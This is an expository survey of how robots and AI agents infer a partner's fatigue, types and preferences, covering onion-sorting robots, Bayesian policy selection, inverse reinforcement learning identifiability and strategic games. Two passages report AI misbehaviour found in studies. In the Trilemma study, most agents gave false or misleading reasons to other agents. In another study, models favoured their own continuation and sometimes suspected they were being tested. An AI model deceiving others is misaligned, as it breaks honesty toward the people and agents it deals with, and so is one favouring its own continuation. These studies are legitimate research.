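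The difference matters because people sort much faster than the robot. Sengadu Suresh estimates that a person takes 3 to 5 seconds per onion and a robot at its default speed takes 15 to 20. At the midpoints of those ranges, the team loses about four-fifths of its output when the person stops.

The baseline was Dec-AIRL, an earlier algorithm that does not estimate types. Over 1,000 simulated episodes, the experts sorted an average of 64 onions per episode, the TB-DecAIRL team 56 and the Dec-AIRL team 45. Modelling types thus closed more than half of the gap between the baseline and the experts.

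Five people then worked with the real robot for three rounds with the TB-DecAIRL policy and three with the baseline, and the experimenters timed each team as it sorted 15 onions. The dissertation reports a significant improvement with TB-DecAIRL but does not describe a statistical test. Everyone worked with the TB-DecAIRL policy first, so practice could have improved the baseline's times, while boredom or real tiredness could have worsened them.

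The person also turned her thumb down to tell the robot she was tired and up to tell it she had recovered, so the robot needed only one observation and did not have to interpret ambiguous pauses. At the speeds given above, a pair working without a break would sort 15 onions in a minute or less, which is hardly long enough to tire anyone, and the participants were supposed to imitate the learned human policy. The experiment is therefore evidence that a robot should respond to fatigue, but not that it can detect fatigue from the way someone works. A robot programmed to speed up at one gesture and slow down at the other might have done just as well.

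Sengadu Suresh used demonstrations from simulated experts whose types were known, because a camera can record where the onions are but not whether a sorter feels tired. The belief module also learned from the simulator's correct labels, and its predictions in simulation were almost identical to those of an ordinary Bayesian update.

### Choosing from a library of responses

*Anticipatory Bayesian Policy Selection for Online Adaptation of Collaborative Robots* (Görür, Rosman and Albayrak, 2019) treats a person's current tiredness and their tendency to tire as separate problems. In the paper's simulated factory, a person has to inspect products and put them in containers before the conveyor carries them away, and a robot can wait, point to the product or take over. While the person works, the robot estimates whether she is tired, distracted or unable to do the task. These states are temporary,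 while her type is a combination of longer-lasting traits: expertise, attention, stamina and collaborativeness.

The first three traits affect what a person can do or keep doing, so they are not preferences. Collaborativeness, or how readily she accepts help, is partly a preference about who does what, like the one the dishwasher robot had to learn. But she may also refuse help because she distrusts the robot. The simulated people became less collaborative when the robot interfered with tasks they were about to do.

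The robot has a library of 20 policies, each computed in advance for different assumptions about people, such as how quickly they tire. Görür and colleagues also made 16 simulated types with extreme values of the four traits. They ran every policy with every type for 50 tasks, 16,000 in all, and recorded what the robot observed and how much reward it earned. After each task with a new person, the robot updates its belief about her type τ:

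β_t(τ) ∝ P(σ_t | τ, π_t) · β_(t−1)(τ).

Here σ_t summarises six signals, such as whether the person was idle, looked around or warned the robot off, and π_t is the policy the robot used. The likelihood must depend on the policy because a person has no reason to warn off a robot that never interferes.

The robot then chooses the policy most likely to earn more than the best reward it currently expects. Suppose one policy always earns 5, while another earns 8 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The first is better on average, but it can never earn more than 5, so the robot tries the second. This rule encourages exploration, and the policy it selects may not be a best response.

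With a single unfamiliar person, the robot performed almost as well as the best policy in its library after six tasks. In a harder test, it worked with ten new simulated people in turn, for 30 tasks each, and was not told when one person replaced another. Compared with a robot that always used the policy with the best overall record in training, it succeeded in 92 per cent of tasks instead of 84, took 26.0 seconds per task instead of 30.5, and received 31 warnings instead of 75. With people who disliked interference, it tended to wait and let them finish, even when that took longer.

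The robot's average reward stayed almost level across the changes, which is better than the update formula would suggest. The formula has no switching probability, and the algorithm does not reset the belief when a new person arrives, so evidence from one shift should slow recognition in the next. The reward may have stayed level because a policy can suit several types, so the robot can choose well without identifying the right one. Görür and colleagues did not test a version with type transitions, so the experiment doesn't show how much difference they would make.

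All of these people were simulated. *FABRIC* (Görür, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) later reported user studies in which a robot worked for hours without stopping and adapted as people's behaviour and expertise changed. The studies found gains in efficiency and in people's trust in the robot.

### When the preference itself drifts

Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, study partners whose preferences change. A person picks up an object, such as a bowl, and the robot decides where to put it. If the person would rather have it elsewhere, she moves it. One person might arrange a dishwasher by size and another by material, and both are equally valid. The hidden variable is therefore a preference type, which the robot tries to adopt, whereas the onion-sorting robot tried to make up for its partner's fatigue.

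The type is a table θ with a score for every combination of object and location. The robot puts each object in the location with the highest score for that object. When the person moves an object, the robot subtracts a fixed amount α from the object's score for the location the robot chose and adds α to its score for the location the person chose.

This method has no posterior or switching probability, but it avoids the problem of the fixed-type belief because a long period of agreement does not make the robot harder to correct. Suppose that α is 1 and both shelves start at 0 for a certain bowl. The robot puts the bowl on the top shelf and the person moves it to the bottom one, so the top shelf's score falls to −1 and the bottom shelf's rises to 1. From then on the robot places the bowl correctly and the scores stay the same, however often she uses it. If she later wants it on top, one correction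 brings both scores back to 0 and a second, if needed, puts the top shelf ahead.

The robot gets its initial scores from a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, trained on 1,000 simulated preferences. Newman and colleagues compared this robot with one that learned its scores from scratch and one that kept retraining the whole transformer. They ran 20 episodes with 5, 10 or 25 objects and an equal number of locations, and changed the person's preference after the tenth episode.

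All three robots became less accurate after the change, but the one with pretrained scores lost the least accuracy. With 25 objects, however, it recovered more slowly than the transformer. Newman and colleagues think this is because the transformer made better use of the larger amount of data. The way the scores are updated probably contributed too, since each correction changes only two of the table's 625 scores and teaches the robot nothing directly about other objects. But an update takes 1,250 arithmetic operations, compared with about 400 million for the transformer, so the robot can learn during the task without making the person wait.

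The test changed the preference all at once, so it doesn't show how well the robot would follow a gradual drift. It also used simulated people whose corrections always reflected their current preference. A real person might put a bowl on the wrong shelf because she was tired, and the robot would change its scores just as much as if she had changed her mind.

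## Language-model agents working with an unfamiliar partner

An agent that uses HBA computes its actions from its belief about the partner, so it switches actions whenever a new belief makes another one better. A language model has no such built-in link, so it can correctly describe what its partner is doing and then choose an action that doesn't fit that description.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

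Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, separate two abilities. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do. Functional theory of mind is the ability to respond well to that agent, which they measure by regret:

Δ = Σ_t (r\*_t − r_t).

Here r_t is the agent's reward in round t, and r\*_t is the reward it would have earned with the best policy against that partner. People who can predict a partner normally use the prediction when they act, so tests designed for people tend to measure only prediction.

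The simplest experiment was 100 rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors against a partner who always played the same move. A win was worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so picking at random gives an average regret of 1 per round. The researchers had each model predict the partner's move and choose its own in separate prompts. They also calculated the regret each model would have had if it had acted on its predictions.

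| Player | Partner's moves predicted | Regret per round if it acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| LLaMA-2 70B Chat | 92% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 97% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 64% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The LLaMA model predicted most of its partner's moves but played only slightly better than chance. The DeepSeek model, which was trained to reason step by step, played well although its predictions were often wrong. Good play doesn't prove that an agent has a good model of its partner, because the agent can learn that Paper keeps winning without predicting that its partner will play Rock.

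The researchers also tried the Battle of the Sexes, a coordination game like Anna and Ben's. Even when they told LLaMA-3 70B what its partner was about to play, it lost 1.34 points per round compared with the best policy. The simple learning program lost 0.21, although it had to discover both the payoffs and the partner's habit. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but researchers still distinguish between knowing something and acting on it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

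Training may be part of the cause. In *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025) study agents whose partners make suggestions, some helpful and some misleading. They prove that, in their model, standard methods of training on human preferences generally produce agents that respond suboptimally to these suggestions. Such an agent treats a suggestion as one more part of the conversation and doesn't learn to judge how following it would affect the task.

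### Tracking the partner's current skill

In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) look for the same gap in a longer task. The task, Burrito, is a version of Overcooked in which two cooks prepare meat or mushrooms, boil rice, wash plates and assemble burritos. A language model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, chooses among 27 skills, and a fixed controller carries out the chosen skill, which can take up to 30 steps. If the partner changes jobs during that time, the agent may continue with a plan that no longer makes sense.

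The researchers' agent, BayesBeliefAgent, therefore combines the language model with a separate program that tracks the partner's skill. The tracker's belief that the partner is carrying out skill ψ is

b(ψ) ∝ b₀(ψ) · Π_l π(a_l | τ_l, ψ).

Here b₀ is the prior, a_l is the partner's action at step l, and τ_l is what the agent has observed by then. The product covers the partner's actions since finishing the last skill, up to ten. The partner's way of moving is unknown, so the agent takes π from its own controller. The likelihood is therefore the probability that the agent would make the same move if it were carrying out ψ. If a partner washes plates in an unusual way, the agent might infer that they are doing something else.

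The prior comes from the skills that the partner has already finished in the current episode:

b₀(ψ) = (C(ψ) + 1) / Σ (C(ψ′) + 1),

where C(ψ) is the number of times the tracker thinks the partner has completed ψ. Suppose there are six possible skills, and the partner has washed plates three times and served once. The prior is then 0.4 for washing, 0.2 for serving and 0.1 for each of the others. The tracker returns to this prior whenever the partner finishes a skill, so it can follow a change of job without the switching probability that the onion-sorting example used.

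### When to interrupt a plan

Before updating its belief with a new action, the agent checks whether the partner's recent actions fit the skill it currently considers most probable. It multiplies their probabilities under that skill and registers a contradiction if the product is below 0.04. It then interrupts its own skill only if four other conditions hold:

- The same partner skill has been the most probable for at least three updates.
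- The agent gave that skill a probability of at least 0.65.
- The agent is in the middle of a skill of its own.
- The six-step waiting period after its last interruption is over.

Suppose the agent believes with probability 0.8 that the partner is washing plates and with probability 0.2 that they are preparing meat. The partner then makes a move that has probability 0.02 if they are washing plates and 0.6 if they are preparing meat. This move contradicts the agent's current estimate. After the update, the agent believes with probability 0.88 that the partner is preparing meat, and the same move is no longer surprising. An agent that updated before checking for a contradiction could miss it.

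As Goel and colleagues write the formula, enough ordinary moves together can also cross the threshold. For example, if ten moves each have a probability of 0.7, the product is 0.028. The other conditions don't rule out such false alarms.

After an interruption, the language model receives the new belief and some suggestions for complementary work, then chooses another skill. It doesn't calculate a best response or an equilibrium, so it may not choose well even when the belief is correct.

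### Twelve cooks with lasting preferences

Goel and colleagues tested the agent with twelve partners, each trained on the task reward plus weighted rewards for certain events, much like the partners in ZSC-Eval. The partners form three groups of four:

| Group | Two events with variable weights | Event with a fixed weight |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Plating and washing plates, each −30 or +20 | Delivering dishes, +20 |
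| Cooking | Chopping and putting rice in a pot, each −30 or +20 | Grilling meat, +20 |
| Sourcing | Taking mushrooms and taking rice, each −15 or +10 | Taking meat, +10 |

These weights are a preference type, since every partner also wants the task done. The tracker infers only what the partner is doing now, which is a short-lived behaviour type, and doesn't estimate the weights. A cook who dislikes washing plates might still wash one when no clean plates are left, and the tracker would correctly report washing without detecting the dislike.

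The counts in the prior are the closest thing to a record of the partner's lasting preferences, but they also reflect what the kitchen needed, and the agent discards them at the end of the episode. To learn the weights, the agent would have to compare each of the partner's choices with the alternatives available at the time.

### Correct beliefs and unsuitable actions

The researchers compared BayesBeliefAgent with ProAgent, a language-model planner that doesn't interrupt a skill when its partner changes jobs, and with TALENTS, the agent that learns clusters of partner strategies. These are average scores with GPT-4o as the planner for both language-model agents:

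| Kitchen and partners | BayesBeliefAgent | ProAgent | TALENTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, logistics | 1,533 | 732 | 1,212 |
| Open, cooking | 337 | 388 | 398 |
| Open, sourcing | 1,420 | 549 | 1,101 |
| Ring, logistics | 663 | 313 | 1,019 |
| Ring, cooking | 231 | 161 | 935 |
| Ring, sourcing | 506 | 271 | 1,237 |

In a third kitchen, Forced Coordination, BayesBeliefAgent scored between 9 and 18, while TALENTS scored between 34 and 53. Goel and colleagues attribute much of the remaining shortfall to the language model's planning. Switching to GPT-5.2 raised some scores and lowered others.

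They also measured the belief-action gap, which is the share of decisions with a correct estimate of the partner's skill at which the agent still chooses or continues an unsuitable skill. With interruptions, the gap was 0.20 in Open, 0.28 in Ring and 0.42 in Forced Coordination. For the comparison agent, it was 0.41, 0.38 and 0.47. The two agents identified the partner's skill about equally often, so the difference came from how they used this information.

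The comparison agent appears as ProAgent in the results, but every difference matches those reported elsewhere in the paper for a version of BayesBeliefAgent that cannot interrupt itself. If the researchers used that version, the shared tracker would explain why the two agents were equally accurate, and the comparison would isolate the effect of interruptions. Interruptions reliably reduced the gap in five of seven settings but reliably raised the score in only two, Open with logistics partners and Open with sourcing partners.

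One reason may be how the researchers defined a suitable skill. For each job the partner might do, they wrote a fixed list of complementary jobs, which doesn't change with the state of the kitchen. Doing the same job as the partner always counts as unsuitable, even if there is enough of that work for two.

Another test separated the two uses of the belief. In Open with logistics partners, the agent scored 1,080 without any belief, 1,190 when the language model could read the belief, and 1,405 when the belief only triggered interruptions. With both, it scored 1,533. The scores varied widely, and in Ring with sourcing partners the agent without a belief had the highest average.

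Replanning more often didn't consistently raise scores. BayesBeliefAgent replanned between 0.3 and 9.3 times per episode on average, while agents that replanned at regular intervals, after certain events or on another language model's advice did so between 6 and 169 times. In Open with logistics partners, BayesBeliefAgent averaged 2 replans and the others 43, 169 and 119, with similar scores. But in Open with cooking partners, the agent that replanned at regular intervals scored 515, compared with 337 for BayesBeliefAgent.

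Goel and colleagues describe the reduction in replanning as one order of magnitude in the abstract and roughly two in the introduction. In Open and Ring, the other methods replanned about 6 to 85 times as often, so the abstract's figure is closer for most settings. Ratios above 100 occur only in Forced Coordination, where the agents scored almost nothing. The experiments did not include human partners, who might change jobs for reasons that a list of kitchen skills doesn't cover.

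### Language models that favour some tasks

A language model may also be the partner whose preferences another agent has to infer. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) study such preferences through models' choices, an approach economists call revealed preference. They placed GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1 in a fictitious environment where models earn credits by completing tasks and spend them on computing. The models gave up some credits to do kinds of work they favoured. Sol favoured routine data annotation over tutoring, and its reasoning summaries described annotation as easier or more reliable. Fable favoured a varied mix of tasks.

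The researchers then tested whether a model would give up favoured tasks for a counterpart. In one menu, Sol could do six annotation tasks and leave its counterpart six tutoring tasks, or it could swap one of its own annotation tasks for tutoring, which would give the counterpart two annotation tasks in place of tutoring. Both options paid each model 10 credits. GLM received the same menus, while Fable chose between more variety for itself and more for its counterpart.

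Giving up a favoured task in a single encounter is better evidence that a model cares about its counterpart's preferences than giving up credits would be. A model might give credits to a counterpart that would use them for goals they share, whereas a favoured task has little value except to the model that does it.

Perrault and Wilder described the counterpart in seven ways, ranging from the model's own continuation to an unfamiliar model that spends spare resources on video games. They also varied the setting. In the baseline, the counterpart would not learn of the choice. In the second, future partners would see it. In the third, the prompt described a training evaluation that rewarded average credits over many episodes.

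In the baseline, Sol accepted the trade nearly half the time for its own continuation and less often for other counterparts, including a "fork" that the prompt described in the same words as the continuation, apart from the label. Because the two counterparts would be equally useful, Perrault and Wilder take the difference as evidence that Sol gives more weight to a counterpart it regards as closer to itself. Sol gave up favoured tasks more often when its choices were public, which suggests that reputation also mattered. GLM behaved similarly. Fable nearly always accepted the less favoured work, and making its choices public had little effect.

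None of the descriptions told the model which tasks the counterpart favoured. A refusal could therefore mean that the model didn't care about the counterpart, or that it didn't expect the counterpart to share its preferences. The second explanation is less likely for a copy than for an unfamiliar model, so part of the difference in results between counterparts could come from the models' guesses about preferences. Telling the model the counterpart's favourite task would separate the two explanations.

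Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour changes greatly with the wording of the task and the role the prompt suggests, so these results may not hold in other settings. The models may also have recognised the test. That possibility came up in 19 per cent of GLM's sampled baseline responses, 4 per cent of Fable's and almost none of Sol's. However, a model can suspect a test without mentioning it.

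### Guessing a colleague's undisclosed wish

An agent acting for a person may have to infer what another agent's user wants when that agent has reason to hide it. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company where personal agents assign four employees to two projects. Alice and Carol, both data scientists, must take different projects, so one of them must work with Bob. Both privately refuse to work with him because of his harassment and sexist comments, but neither has told the other. Their agents find this in private messages and, in the main experiment, are instructed not to reveal it. Everyone wants the projects staffed, but only 16 of 70 runs with open-weight models ended with a valid assignment.

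The agents' explanations were a poor guide to these preferences. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons, such as claiming that their employee was well suited to the other project. A colleague who believed these reasons would infer that the agents were enthusiastic about that project, rather than that they wanted to avoid Bob.

Nevertheless, in 62 of 82 runs under the strictest confidentiality instructions, one data scientist's agent considered the possibility that the other data scientist also wanted to avoid Bob, usually by reasoning from its own employee's secret. The researchers found these cases by searching the agents' reasoning for certain phrases, so they may have missed some. The agents may not have believed what they considered. And because the other data scientist wanted to avoid Bob in every run, the count doesn't show whether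 the agents could tell a colleague with this wish from one without it.

The evidence that such a guess leads to cooperation is much weaker than the 62 runs might suggest. Taraz and colleagues describe a run from the main experiment in which Alice's agent proposed Carol for the project with Bob. The agent then reasoned that Carol might also want to avoid Bob, and privately offered to take the problem to their manager with her. Taraz and colleagues mention similar runs, but individual examples cannot establish that agents cooperate more when they make this guess.

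In another set of experiments, Alice and Carol had already told each other that they wanted to avoid Bob. In 105 runs, Alice's agent read that conversation and then wrote to Carol. In 74 of these runs, the agent made a cooperative gesture, such as declining to push Carol into working with Bob. In 26 others, it pushed for either Alice or Carol to take the project with Bob and made no such gesture. Some of the agents in these 26 runs acknowledged in their reasoning that both employees wanted to avoid Bob, but treated protecting Alice as their only duty.

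## When different preferences produce the same behaviour

A partner's preferences can stay unknown even if he does nothing to hide them. Suppose two people assemble furniture from parts on both sides of a bench, and one of them nearly always takes parts from the left. He may prefer that side, or he may prefer the right and go left only because those parts are nearer. If both types take a left-hand part with probability 0.9, each left-hand choice multiplies the odds between them by 0.9/0.9 = 1, and each right-hand choice by 0.1/0.1 = 1. An observer who starts by assigning probability 0.5 to each type will still do so however many choices he sees.

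She can learn more by moving the parts so that both sides are equally near. A partner who prefers the left then chooses the left with probability 0.9, and one who prefers the right chooses it with probability 0.2. A single left-hand choice raises her belief that he prefers the left to 0.9/1.1, or 0.82, and a right-hand choice lowers it to 0.11.

Under softmax choice with β = 1, if the partner takes the left with probability 0.9, the left is worth 2.20 more to him than the right. For the first type, this difference comes entirely from liking the left side. The second type likes the left side 1.39 less than the right, but its nearness is worth 3.58 to him. In the original layout, his choices depend only on the sum of these two values, so more data only measure that sum more precisely. His preference type is therefore not identifiable there, but it becomes identifiable when the distances are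 equal.

### Differences that never affect a choice

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this experimental unidentifiability, because another experiment could resolve it. They contrast it with representational unidentifiability, in which two reward functions lead to the same choices in every possible environment. If an agent always takes its best action, adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by a positive number doesn't change its choices. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

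A reward that is the same everywhere makes every action equally good, so it fits any behaviour. No experiment can rule it out, so Amin and Singh only require a method to succeed when the true reward is not constant.

They regard representational ambiguity as superficial, since it is only a choice of units. The units don't matter for predicting an agent, but a partner may need them. The dishwasher robot added the person's reward to its own, so it needed the person's liking for cups and its own difficulty in holding them to be on the same scale. Softmax choice provides a scale only if β is known, because doubling every reward has the same effect on behaviour as doubling β.

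Amin and Singh illustrate experimental ambiguity with an agent that always takes a shortest path through a maze to square x. The agent may find only x rewarding, or it may also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on some of those paths. Moving the walls can show that the agent does value y, and another maze can show how much. If the agent heads for y, 4 steps away, instead of x, 11 steps away, and its discount factor is 0.8, then y is worth at least 0.8⁷ of x, or about a fifth.

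An experimenter who can design any environment can recover an agent's reward quickly. She first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, she then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. Each choice halves the range in which that state's reward can lie. She can test all the states at once, so ten environments narrow each reward to about a thousandth of the distance between worst and best. But the method assumes that the agent chooses perfectly, and a single mistake would make her discard the half of the range that contains the true reward.

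Real experimenters usually have fewer options. For these cases, Amin and Singh propose choosing the available environment guaranteed to eliminate the most candidate rewards. In their simulations, the experimenter could only place walls in a 10 × 10 maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best of many estimates was wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

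### A reward now or a reward later

When a task has many steps, an agent may choose an action for its own sake or for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show exactly how much ambiguity this creates for an agent that uses softmax choice. They assume that the observer already knows the agent's policy π, the probabilities T of moving between states, the discount factor γ and β. Then for any function v that assigns a number to each state, the reward

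f(s, a) = (1/β) · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

produces exactly that policy, and v(s) is the value the agent expects from state s onwards. Every reward that fits the policy has this form. The behaviour therefore fixes the reward only up to an arbitrary value function. If v is zero everywhere, the formula gives the reward that Yu and colleagues used to explain any fixed cooking policy.

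Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n unknowns, one for each state.

Suppose the partner at the bench ends up beside a window whenever he fetches a left-hand part and beside a door whenever he fetches a right-hand one, and then returns to the bench. He goes left with probability 0.9, β is 1 and γ is 0.9. If v is zero, he values fetching a left-hand part 2.20 more than fetching a right-hand one. But if v is 2.44 at the window and zero elsewhere, he doesn't care which part he fetches and gets a reward of 2.44 from being at the window. The discounted value of the window, 0.9 × 2.44, is also 2.20. No number of trips to the bench would separate these explanations, but changes to the task would:

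| Situation | Chance he goes left if he likes left-hand parts | Chance he goes left if he likes the window |
|---|---|---|
| Usual task, γ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Future matters less, γ = 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Task ends as soon as he has the part | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Window and door change places | 0.90 | 0.10 |

An observer can't easily change how patient somebody is, but can get the same effect as a lower discount factor by using a task that may stop without warning after any step.

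Cao and colleagues prove that two settings can be enough to recover the whole reward up to a constant. The agent must have the same reward function in both, but the discount factors or the transition probabilities must differ. The two settings must also be value-distinguishing. Let γ and T belong to the first setting and γ̃ and T̃ to the second. The condition is that if two functions w and w̃ satisfy

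w(s) − γ · Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ · Σ_s′ T̃(s′ | s, a) · w̃(s′)

for every state and action, then at least one of them is constant. In other words, no change in how the agent values the states could cancel out in both settings. With ten states and four actions there are 40 equations and only 20 unknowns, so the condition usually holds if the actions have sufficiently varied effects.

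The bench example fails this test. Changing γ shows whether the partner likes the window, but he might also enjoy every moment at the bench, whichever part he fetches. His behaviour couldn't show that enjoyment, because he can't choose to spend more or less time at the bench.

The settings should also differ a lot. If γ changed only from 0.9 to 0.85, a partner who likes the window would go left with probability 0.89 instead of 0.90, and detecting that difference would take thousands of choices. Cao and colleagues note more generally that when two settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policy can become large errors in the reward.

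They also show that a single setting can be enough if the task has a known end. The reward for each action must stay the same throughout, the observer must know what the final state is worth, and the available sequences of actions must lead through the states in sufficiently different ways. Near the end, few future rewards are left that could explain a choice, so the agent's late choices help to interpret its earlier ones. This suits joint tasks that people finish, such as putting up a shelf, but the observer must see the task many times to learn how choices change as the end approaches.

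Many standard methods avoid the problem by assumption. Cao and colleagues note that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common approach based on softmax choice, often in effect treats the agent as caring only about immediate reward. In the bench example, this method would lead us to conclude that the partner likes left-hand parts, even if he only wanted to stand by the window.

### What repeated tasks add

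Long-term partners usually do more than one task together. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an agent that acts for the same person in a series of tasks. The person always maximises θ + R, where R is the known reward for the present task and θ is a private reward that stays the same across tasks. In their example of a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a particular space, while θ covers the person's idea of good driving, such as not boxing in the neighbouring cars. A joint task has much the same structure, since both partners know what the finished shelf is worth but only the partner being modelled knows how he likes to build it.

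The known task reward fixes the scale of the private reward θ. A person whose private reward is 2θ will give up twice as much task reward for what he likes as one whose private reward is θ, so the two will behave differently in some task. The only change to θ that leaves behaviour the same in every task is adding a constant.

If the agent chooses the tasks, it can measure θ by binary search. Suppose using the left side is worth between −1 and 1 points more to the partner than using the right. The first task gives the same points for both sides. If he goes left, the next task offers him 0.5 extra points for going right. Each task halves the range, so ten tasks reduce it from 2 points to about 0.002. This kind of search can cover every state at once, so the number of demonstrations grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the error the agent will accept.

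Usually the agent cannot choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues let it propose a plan for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the agent's plan is more than ε worse than the best plan. The agent keeps a region that contains every value of θ it still considers possible, and plans as though the true θ were at the centre. Each correction rules out half of the region, and the agent then encloses what is left in the smallest possible ellipsoid, which becomes the new region. With d unknown components, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes, whatever the sequence of tasks.

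This guarantee limits the agent's mistakes but does not ensure that it will ever find θ. If the same task with the same reward comes up every day, the agent can copy the person perfectly after one demonstration, but it learns nothing more about why the person acts that way. Similarly, the observer at the original bench can leave the left-hand parts to her partner for years without knowing whether he likes that side. She needs to find out only if the layout changes.

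### Why games are harder

At the bench, the partner's reward depended only on what he did and where things were. In most joint tasks it depends on what both agents do, while his policy describes only his own choices. Freihaut and Ramponi (2025), in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show what this leaves unknown. Suppose that the observer takes action b with probability ν(b). In a game with a single step, a partner who uses softmax choice then compares his actions by their average rewards,

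R̄(a) = Σ_b ν(b) · R(a, b).

At best, his behaviour reveals these averages up to a constant. It doesn't reveal the reward for each pair of actions.

The shelf worker gets 6 if he and the observer both use order A, 4 if both use order B, and 0 if they differ. If the observer uses A half the time, A is worth 3 to the worker on average and B is worth 2, so with β = 1 he picks A with probability 0.73. A worker who works alone and values A at 1 more than B would also pick A with probability 0.73. If the observer changes to B for good, the first worker will pick A with probability 0.02, while the second will still pick it with probability 0.73.

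Players who always take their best action reveal even less. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version of the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 3 each if both hunt stag, 1 each if both hunt hare and nothing if they choose different animals. An observer who sees them both hunt stag learns only that neither would gain by switching alone. The payoffs could equally be 2 for both hunting stag, −1 for both hunting hare and 0 for choosing differently, and then hunting hare together would no longer be an equilibrium.

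An observer can use occasional slips to estimate the size of the payoff differences. Suppose the two hunters have the same payoffs, but β is 0.5 for one and 1 for the other, and the observer knows this. They then hunt stag 78 and 89 per cent of the time. Since each faces a different partner, their choices give two equations, much like observing one agent in two settings. Solving these shows that stag is worth about 3 more than hare if the other hunts stag, and hare about 1 more than stag if the other hunts hare. These differences don't determine the payoffs themselves.

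Freihaut and Ramponi also rely on softmax choice to give the game a unique equilibrium, but a coordination game can have more than one softmax equilibrium. If both shelf workers prefer A and β is 1, each picks A with probability 0.997 in one equilibrium and B with probability 0.98 in another. So one preference can still lead to several equilibria, as it could for the two arms at the table. An observer doesn't have this problem if she knows her own policy and her partner responds to it, because his softmax response to a given policy is unique.

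Another ambiguity remains even if she tries every policy. Suppose her partner hates the noise of her drill equally, whichever part he is fetching. The noise then lowers his reward by the same amount for every action, so it doesn't affect his choice in a single step. She could predict him perfectly and still not know that he wants her to stop. In a longer task he might be able to act on this dislike, for example by hiding the drill.

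Recovering more of the reward requires assumptions about its structure. Freihaut and Ramponi consider separable rewards, which are the sum of one term for each player:

R(a, b) = R_1(a) + R_2(b).

Averaging over the observer's actions now adds the same amount to all of the partner's options. In a single-step game with known β, his choices therefore reveal R_1 up to a constant, whatever she does, but nothing about R_2, which might include his feelings about the drill. Freihaut and Ramponi work out the zero-sum case, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In that case the other player's behaviour gives information about R_2, and the reward can be identified up to a constant.

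Other work also focuses on zero-sum games. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) gives conditions under which softmax play determines a single reward function, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) is an attempt to estimate the players' rationality and rewards together. Partners in a joint task are not opponents, so these results don't apply to them directly.

Separability also poorly describes any task that requires coordination. The value of using order A on the shelf depends on whether the other worker uses it too, and no sum of two separate terms can express that. It is more realistic to assume that the part of the reward that depends on both agents is public, and that the private part depends only on the partner's own action. The dishwasher robot's model has this form, so the person's preferences among their own contributions are identifiable in principle.

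### A reward good enough to predict responses

For many purposes, an observer needs to know only how her partner will respond to her actions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) adopts this goal in a model where a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds by softmax choice. The leader estimates the follower's reward, then picks the policy that would be best for her if the estimate were right. Her loss is the difference between what this policy earns against the real follower and what the best policy would have earned. A reward is strategically identifiable if she can learn it well enough to make this loss as small as she likes.

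Many errors about a partner's preferences therefore don't affect predictions of behaviour. The leader doesn't need to know the hunters' exact payoffs, because the two differences are enough to predict their responses. She also doesn't need to know that her partner dislikes the drill, unless she cares about his comfort as well as his behaviour.

Bergerault and colleagues prove that even this goal can be impossible to achieve if the observer always follows the same policy. Suppose she works on the left with probability q and wants her partner on the left wherever she is. He knows q but has to choose his side before he sees hers. If he likes company, the left is worth q − 0.5 more to him than the right. If he likes to be alone, it is worth 0.5 − q more. As long as she keeps q at 0.5, both types go left half the time, and she can't tell them apart however long she watches.

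With β = 4, always working on the left would bring the sociable partner to the left with probability 0.88, and always working on the right would bring the solitary one there with the same probability. Either policy would bring the other type there with probability only 0.12. If she keeps q at 0.5, she loses 0.38 with either type compared with the best she could do, and with any other q she loses more with one of them. Their proof gives an example of this kind for any fixed policy, and the smallest loss she can guarantee depends only on β.

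She could solve the problem by changing q. The algorithm in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* does this systematically. After a warm-up period, it estimates the follower's reward by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward that makes his past choices most probable. It then picks the leader policy whose response should be most informative about what is still uncertain, observes the response and repeats. The upper bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds after the warm-up, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no method can improve on this rate in the hardest games.

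The theory requires the follower's reward to be a weighted sum of known features. The length of the warm-up grows exponentially with β and with the possible size of the rewards, because a follower who almost always makes the same choice reveals little about how strongly he prefers it.

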